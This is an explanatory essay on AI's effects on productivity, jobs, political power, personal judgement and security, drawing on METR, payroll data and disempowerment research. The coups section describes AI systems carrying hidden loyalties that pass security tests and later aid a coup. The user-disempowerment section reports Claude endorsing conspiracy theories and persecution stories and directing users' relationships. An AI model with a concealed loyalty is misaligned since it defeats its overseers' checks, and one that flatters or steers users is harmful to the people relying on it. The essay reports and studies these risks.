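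A more basic objection is that a few users matter far more than the rest. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to determine the outcome. If AI companies automate their own research, they could produce much stronger systems while ordinary firms are still learning to use the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better AI design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

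Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note in *AI as Normal Technology* that slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to change.

Slow change can still be profound. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. oliviahelens therefore disputes their description of AI as "normal" without disputing their timetable.

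### Why electric motors took forty years

The main historical evidence for a long delay comes from factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners had to arrange machines around the shaft, regardless of the order the work required. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

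The large gains from electricity came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This change required new buildings, new ways of supervising production, and workers with different training and more freedom to make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits were hard to see in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

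Productivity can even fall while a firm reorganises. Suppose an accounting office closes the books of 100 companies a month. It starts using AI, which makes each hour of client work 5 percent more productive, but its staff spend 8 percent of their time redesigning procedures and checking the new system. The office now serves only about 97 companies (92 percent of the old hours, times 1.05). When the redesign is finished, it can serve 120. Measured productivity drops and then rises because the statistics don't count the new procedures, which were never sold, as part of the office's output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

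Flat productivity is therefore compatible with a coming boom, but it is not evidence of one, since a useless technology also leaves productivity flat.

### Whether AI will take as long

In several ways, AI is easier to adopt than electric motors were. An office can start using it without a new building, whereas a factory owner had reason to put off replacing a sound old building for decades. AI also takes instructions in ordinary language, and it can do part of the installation itself by moving old records, drafting new procedures and writing the software that connects it to a firm's ledger.

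Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas firms had to rebuild jobs around earlier technologies. It adds that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries could outcompete slower rivals, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. A new accounting firm that uses AI from the start has no old procedures to redesign, so an industry could change even if its established firms never did.

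OpenAI sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that AI is still hard to install. Nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day. The models were available immediately, but most people had not learned when to choose them.

Some signs of deeper use have appeared since. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. This is better evidence of change than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, though it does not show how much work respondents now give to AI.

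Office work will probably change faster than factories did, because firms can replace software and procedures sooner than buildings. The forty years that factories took is too long a forecast for a small accounting practice, but it may be more accurate for courts, hospitals and air traffic control, which in the United States still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. AI can help write a new procedure, but it cannot by itself give regulators, insurers or patients a reason to trust that procedure.

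### What happens to individual tasks

Software development offers the best evidence on how AI affects individual tasks, since programmers adopted AI early and few regulations restrict their use of it. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR let 16 experienced developers choose tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). On average, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

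That result is now out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI appeared to cut task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR's new trial probably understates how much AI speeds up developers. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which removed the tasks where AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers found it hard to record their time when they did other work while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably speeds developers up now, but that the trial is weak evidence of how much. It is changing the trial's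 design.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value rises less than speed partly because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive chart in minutes that would once have taken days, even though her project barely needs it.

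Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect the published work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both had overstated it.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports a study of 100,000 developers that compares how much code they wrote with how much software they released. The two measures give very different estimates of how much AI helps.

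| Measure | Developers with AI compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 8 times as many |
| Speed, as workers report it | 3 times as fast |
| Value, as workers report it | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Software releases | 1.3 times as many |
| Speed in METR's second trial | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast |

The rows cover different people and dates, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. But they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, which is the weak-link argument applied to a single job. A software engineer decides what to build, builds it, and then tests it and takes responsibility for it. AI has greatly shortened the building step, and the other two now limit how much gets finished.

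Narayanan and Kapoor expect the two outer steps to keep resisting automation, partly because today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release its code unchecked. That reason will weaken if reliability improves. Their other reason is that somebody must be accountable for the product, which depends on law and custom. In any case, 30 percent more finished software is a large gain compared with ordinary productivity growth of around 1.5 percent a year.

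### What has happened to jobs

The clearest change in employment is among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19 percent relative to the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

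Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no widespread job loss across the economy. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and in those that rely on textbook knowledge. For example, a language model can supply the rules for recording a lease that a new accountant has learned, but an experienced accountant also knows which of a client's explanations to doubt.

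The pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates and remote work. It is weaker when they account for education, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

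Other American evidence is consistent with this. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Anthropic (2026) cites a study by Massenkoff and McCrory, alongside the payroll research, as evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations. McCrory is an economist at Anthropic, so this support is not wholly independent. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Their method misses engineers who started their own businesses.

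The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the gap comes from people employers never hired.

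The 1.5 million figure is a departure from a trend that might have changed even without AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists other ways in which exposed occupations differ, including pandemic over-hiring and dependence on immigrants. The timing also gives reason for doubt, because white-collar employment began falling in early 2023, when AI could do very little paid work unaided. Two years later, AI was still slowing experienced programmers down in METR's trial.

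However, employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had introduced. AI can therefore reduce hiring before it raises productivity. Some of those jobs would come back if the expected gains did not arrive.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, its founder attributed them to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies on its mass-layoff form whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. AI could also have led firms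 to hire fewer people, which the form does not cover.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, and the study ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were widely available, so the results show that early use changed little but provide almost no evidence about 2026.

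### What has happened to output

AI affects GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies spend money to build data centres, and firms may produce more because they use AI. The spending raises GDP while construction continues, even if using AI never increases firms' output.

Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, which made it a leading driver of growth in private investment. Output rises by less than the spending because imported equipment does not count towards GDP.

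Official GDP figures may understate American growth because they miss most of the income that NVIDIA generates in the United States. That income is hard to trace because NVIDIA designs its chips there but has other companies manufacture them, mostly abroad. In an August 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowers measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, as much as the economy's entire growth rate today.

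Correcting the error would raise measured growth, but it would not show that AI has made its users more productive. The missing income comes from selling chips, and customers can buy chips that never pay off.

### Why the same data fit two futures

So far, people use AI for too little of their work for its effect to show clearly in national productivity. Korinek and colleagues' starting figures for mid-2026 imply that people use it for about 1.4 percent of all work. With the productivity gain from their "substantial" scenario, their formula gives a total gain of about 0.4 percent. A gain that small, spread over several years, is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

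If the share of work done with AI has been doubling each year, that growth could stop at 5 percent because the remaining tasks are too hard or too risky, or it could continue until at least 2030.

| Year | Share of work if use stops at 5 percent | Productivity gain | Share of work if use keeps doubling | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
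| 2027 | 2.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 2.8 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 2028 | 5.0 percent | 1.4 percent | 5.6 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 2029 | 5.0 percent | 1.4 percent | 11.2 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 2030 | 5.0 percent | 1.4 percent | 22.4 percent | 6.0 percent |

The two futures are nearly identical until 2028, and the J-curve could hide the difference for longer. It is therefore too early to treat normal growth in 2026 as proof that AI will have a modest effect, or the shortage of jobs for graduates as the beginning of mass unemployment.

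New kinds of work could also keep employment steady while AI takes over old tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that professions which had appeared since 1940 accounted for 60 percent of jobs by 2018. But that change took nearly eighty years, so it does not show that new work can appear as quickly as AI might remove old work.

### Observations that would separate them

The most direct test of AI's spread is the share of working hours in which people rely on it, and whether that share keeps rising after they have adopted it for the easy tasks. Comparing employment with output helps show whether AI is behind job losses. If law firms and accounting practices serve more clients with fewer people, AI is a likely cause. If they serve fewer clients too, weak demand or high interest rates would explain the lost jobs better.

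| What to watch | Modest effect | Start of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work done with AI | Level off after early growth | Keep rising, including in difficult work |
| Finished work, such as software releases | Grows much more slowly than AI's raw output | Begins to catch up with it |
| The employment gap for young workers | Stops widening or closes | Reaches experienced workers and affects pay |
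| Productivity of firms that use AI | Stays close to that of similar firms | Pulls ahead after they reorganise |
| New firms built around AI | Remain rare | Take customers from established firms |

Productivity growth is evidence that AI is transforming the economy only if it appears in industries that use AI, because chip makers and data centres could grow fast either way. Unemployment is a late signal, since firms can shrink for years by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic suggests also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the share of income that goes to workers.

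Sarma and colleagues propose two earlier signs that forecasts of slow progress need revising: AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both would be strong evidence of AI's abilities, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, neither would show that the rest of the economy was about to change, so the two sides would still need data on AI use.

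Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) now publishes the payroll figures on young workers every month, so any spread to older workers should show up quickly. Official statistics are slower. Anthropic has called for more funding for statistical agencies and for rules requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how people use their systems.

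## Political power and social ties when human work is no longer needed

States, firms and armies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. An accountant, for example, has some influence over those in power even between elections. Her income tax helps fund the government, her employer would struggle if she and her colleagues walked out, and she could refuse a minister's order to hide a theft in the accounts. AI could remove much of this need for people without being cleverer than those it replaced, because a ruler who wants to run a tax office without clerks needs only competent, obedient software.

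The argument's fourth premise is that present institutions rest on human work being scarce and needed. The political side of this premise may matter more than the economic side, because people who lose their wages can demand compensation only while they still have some power.

### Influence through being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways people keep large systems working in their interest. People act deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or go to court. They also have influence without trying, because an economy or state that depends on human labour and thought has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

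The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies invested in education for this reason, and in South Korea and Taiwan that investment helped bring about democracy two generations later. But ideas about equality and pressure from abroad also spread democracy, so this history does not show that rights would disappear if governments stopped needing workers.

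### The economy, culture and the state

People now direct the economy both by working and by buying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, a smaller share of national income would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what most people want.

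Kulveit and colleagues also describe a pressure to automate that starts before AI can do a job. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants. Firms will then have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to automate.

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from a collapse in labour's share of income, unless ordinary people own much of the capital. Absolute disempowerment also requires governments to let people go without necessities in a very rich economy.

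It is less clear who would direct such an economy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine nearly all activity serving purposes unrelated to people. But if AI systems follow instructions, their owners will decide what they produce, and power will pass to a few people rather than away from humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Oversight would be difficult even with human-level AI, since no owner can read the work of a million agents. Yet executives already control large companies without reading everything their staff write, so control by a few owners seems more likely unless AI goes well beyond human level.

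Kulveit and colleagues apply ideas from evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. This limited how harmful a belief could be, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI that writes, recommends and responds to texts could keep an idea circulating no matter how much the idea harmed people.

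Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm. It spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture could evolve without human interest.

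The state depends on people to pay taxes, provide security and make the legal system work. If AI companies generated most income, the government could fund itself by taxing them and would lose less by neglecting schools. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce its dependence on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could also draft and interpret laws, perhaps so many that citizens would need their own AI to follow them. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI for most of their advice and for the wording of their bills.

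### Why losses in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the connections between these systems can also do damage. People usually expect the systems to correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use economic power to weaken regulation and so gain more of it.

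Redistribution can replace people's lost income but leave them with less political leverage. Suppose an accountant used to pay $20,000 a year in tax and, after losing her job to AI, receives $20,000 a year from a tax on AI companies. The payment keeps her out of poverty, but the government, which would once have lost money by driving her abroad, would now save money. Redistribution therefore protects her only as long as the government continues to respond to people it does not need.

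Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence and even in extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Their case is much stronger for the early steps than for these outcomes. They show which way the incentives would push but not how strongly, and do not identify a point at which people could no longer reverse the change. They suggest measurements that would make the claim easier to test, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

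If AI is widely capable but short of AGI, the people who do the few essential tasks left to humans would have great leverage. If electricians are among them, an electricians' strike could stop a large part of the economy. Partial automation would therefore move power from office workers to a smaller group of workers, who might use it only for themselves. Labour would lose its leverage completely only if machines could do the physical work too.

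### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a society that gets its income from AI to a state that gets its income from oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people generate taxes and profits or can threaten those in charge. A government with oil wells can get its money from oil instead. If AI becomes a similar source of income, governments and companies will have less reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare.

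They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A rich democracy that came to depend on taxes from a few AI companies would become more like an oil state.

But oil wealth has led to very different results. The economist Paul Krugman calls the "resource curse", the theory that resource-rich countries do worse in the long run, familiar but controversial. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, a single autocrat then ruled each for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources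 between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who also use the analogy, overlook such cases when they write in *Position* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman.

Eibl and Hertog found that Gulf rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states when they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine expect this protection to fail with advanced AI, because a government could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. Oman therefore counts against the claim that rulers who don't rely on their people for money always neglect them, but it supports the claim that people need some kind of leverage.

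Norway fits the theory worst. It has invested its oil income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Established democracies could reasonably hope to stay democratic with AI too.

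Norway is still an incomplete test, because its government needs Norwegians. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its schools, ministries and army run on human work. Norway shows that good institutions can survive when a government has a large income that does not depend on its citizens, but no country has tested whether they could survive if the government hardly needed its citizens.

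AI also differs from oil in ways that affect the comparison. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. But an oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people have little to spend, whereas many AI companies sell to households, or to firms that sell to households. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could increasingly trade with one another instead. Anyone with enough chips can also run a model whose developer has published its weights, whereas an oil field can't be copied. If freely available models stay nearly as good as the best ones, income from AI may be harder to monopolise than income from oil.

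### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

A small group could also use AI to take power suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and it can fail when they refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. AI systems in place of those soldiers would have refused only if somebody had designed them to.

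Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to seizing power with AI. A president or general could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, which would pass security tests and then help with a coup once the armed forces had adopted them. Or a few people could gain sole access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

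The last route requires AI far beyond human level, at least in those fields. The other two depend on AI systems being obedient and numerous, so competent human-level AI would in principle be enough. In both, people give the orders and the AI works as they intended, which differs from the danger that AI systems might take power for themselves.

A coup without soldiers would be hard to carry out soon, because holding streets and buildings would take a great many drones or robots, and humanoid robots are still scarce. Desk work is easier to automate. A security service that wants to read everyone's messages has always needed a large staff, any of whom might warn a target or talk to a journalist. Copies of a model with ordinary human ability could do that reading instead. A leader could therefore replace many officials years before replacing soldiers, and during those years a coup could still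 fail because soldiers refused to take part.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit it for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A well-designed system might be a better safeguard than a soldier, since nobody could threaten its family. But the people who control its training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas a plotter has to win over or intimidate soldiers unit by unit.

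### Relying on AI for advice, company and judgement

People also influence one another as friends, advisers and partners, and AI can fill those roles without replacing anyone at work. Kulveit and colleagues note that few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, while AI can offer a version of both at any hour. Someone may benefit greatly from this and still come to rely on AI for judgements she used to make herself or discuss with others.

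In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude, using an automated tool that analyses and groups conversations without showing researchers the raw text. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly her own, or acts against her values. For example, a woman who cares about a forest might ask AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If she submits a comment that misstates her position, her action doesn't match her values, even though her beliefs and judgement are intact.

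A transcript seldom shows what the user really values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated a conversation's *potential* to distort beliefs, judgements or actions. They also rated conditions that could make harm more likely, such as a user being in a vulnerable state.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. The problems were more common in conversations about personal subjects, such as relationships and health, than in technical work.

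The patterns within those cases are more worrying than the rates. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users asked 50 to 100 times in one conversation for the exact wording of romantic messages, which emojis to use, and when to send them. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm, including people who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and people who regretted sending messages it had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

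In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who gave feedback could explain it. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so training could reward the behaviour. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the more disempowering response.

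Even rare problems affect many people when use is widespread. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 800,000 severe cases weekly. The true rate is lower than that for Claude and unknown for ChatGPT. Friends and online forums also flatter people and tell them to leave their partners, and we can't tell from conversations with AI alone whether AI does so more often. The study was not fully independent of the theory it bears on, since two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and the other two were at Anthropic.

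Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to that theory by suggesting that, before AI can compete on its own, people who work with it will outcompete people who don't. If those people let AI make their value judgements, important work could stop reflecting anyone's values even while humans still held all the jobs. So far, the evidence shows harm to a small minority but no general loss of judgement.

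### Votes, property and institutions that adapt

The right to vote does not depend on having a job. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing indefinitely, and suggest that pessimists may be too fatalistic.

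The treatment of pensioners is good evidence that democracies can look after people who do not work. But today's pensioners paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. The owners of AI companies would have no similar reason to think they will need a basic income. Pensioners also live in a state that depends on their children's work. Their example is therefore considerably reassuring about a society in which a third of adults have no work, but much less so about one in which almost nobody works.

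Property rights offer another kind of protection. A retired teacher with shares in a pension fund would gain from AI profits even if no one needed teachers. But many households own very little. Shares also have value only if courts and police enforce ownership, so this protection depends on the same state whose incentives are in doubt.

AI could also give citizens more power. It could help a tenant contest an eviction, or a local group understand a thousand-page bill and organise against it. *July 2026* (Levine, 2026) describes two talks on opposing effects of AI. Seb Krier argued that AI agents would make bargaining and contracts so easy that many specialists could work as independent firms. Erik Brynjolfsson presented work with Zoe Hitzig on how AI could make central planning more feasible by improving the use of data. Both effects are plausible, and theory alone does not determine which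 will dominate. Much probably depends on whether ordinary people can use models nearly as good as those of governments and large companies.

Institutions may adapt to widely capable AI as they did to industry, but AI would weaken the workers' leverage that the earlier reforms relied on. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, when, as Trammell and Ho note, literacy and city life made it easier for large groups to organise and to strike if governments refused them political representation. Even with that leverage, the adjustment was slow. Irwin and colleagues recall that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly.

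Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that human-level AGI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. That seems fair for a complete collapse of democracy in countries with strong institutions. People are much more likely to lose some of their bargaining power, since that requires only that employers and governments need fewer of them.

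### Would redistribution be enough?

The main proposed remedies are a useful test of the argument, because if money alone would solve the problem, loss of work would not threaten people's power. The money itself would have to come from new sources. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2026) for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = L / (1 + εL),

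where L is the labour share and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, but less than 10 percent when the labour share is 10 percent. Korinek and Lockwood expect the taxes that fund modern governments to lose their relevance in stages. At first people would still do most of the consuming, so governments could tax consumption. If AGI systems later absorbed a growing share of resources themselves, governments would have to tax capital.

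Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would pay 10 cents on each dollar of AI it sold. Countries would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so those without AI companies would also receive revenue. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would pay no tax on that AI, so the tax would not directly discourage it from replacing them. Falling prices could also reduce revenue. If the price of a token fell 13-fold in a year, people would have to buy 13 times as many to keep revenue constant.

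Even a tax that raised enough money would leave the government distributing wealth that citizens had not produced, the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Trammell and Ho therefore compare proposals by how much control they give people over capital.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Only through voting for those who tax and regulate firms |
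| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets the government owns | The government can also act as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares or other assets | They receive dividends and may vote as shareholders |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that each owner can direct or shut down | Direct physical control |

The last proposal is deliberately extreme. People who could no longer strike could switch off some machines instead. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that building such off switches into critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous, and use the idea mainly to show what secure control would involve.

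Researchers at Google DeepMind, another company that develops AI, have also treated income and power as separate problems. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for their feasibility, their durability across scenarios, and their effects on welfare and on people's agency and democratic power. A DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. A negative income tax would protect living standards whether AI displaced few workers or many, but on Trammell and Ho's scale it gives citizens no more control than a basic income does.

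*Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent national stake in major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion, and has cited the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the plan would also give the government more leverage over citizens unless they kept firm control of it. Shares in people's own names would reduce that risk, though a government could still confiscate them. People are in a better position to secure either form of ownership while employers and governments still need their work.

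## Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control without superintelligence

AI changes wages, growth and political bargaining only after it has spread through a great many workplaces, but as Kapoor and Narayanan noted, attackers don't have to wait for that. If AI does 1 percent of a country's work, GDP barely moves, but one group can do enormous harm by using AI to shut down the country's hospitals. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) argues that people could use AI to design biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks even if it never automates much labour. Qureshi expects wide automation to make these dangers worse, because new weapons might then be developed faster than protection against them.

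Great harm does not always transform society. Muehlhauser's rough threshold for a reversal of the Industrial Revolution is the death of 15 percent of humanity. Cyberattacks have killed far fewer people than that, but in the worst case, biological weapons or AI systems that nobody controls could kill more.

### Software flaws in 2026

Attackers often break into computers through flaws in software. By mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

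Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed steady, the total has more than doubled, so the number exploited has probably doubled too, to about 1,400. These figures are a poor measure of harm, because one exploited flaw may expose a shop's mailing list while another stops a waterworks. The flaws also existed before anyone recorded them, and a program's maker can repair a flaw once it knows about it.

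AI has made software flaws easy to find, but repairing them is slower because somebody still has to write each fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

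AI can make attacks more common without being better at them than a human criminal. Suppose a skilled criminal needs a week to break into a small accounting firm, and the theft brings in $2,000. Few would bother. If AI can do the same work for $50, nearly every small firm becomes worth robbing. Defenders can use equally cheap AI to search their own systems for weaknesses first, so who gains the advantage depends largely on how fast defenders can fix what they find. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The companies know the technology well, but several of them also sell protection against attacks.

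### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws belong to the mathematics itself and have always been there. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The US government wants everyone to adopt those standards quickly, and the two companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

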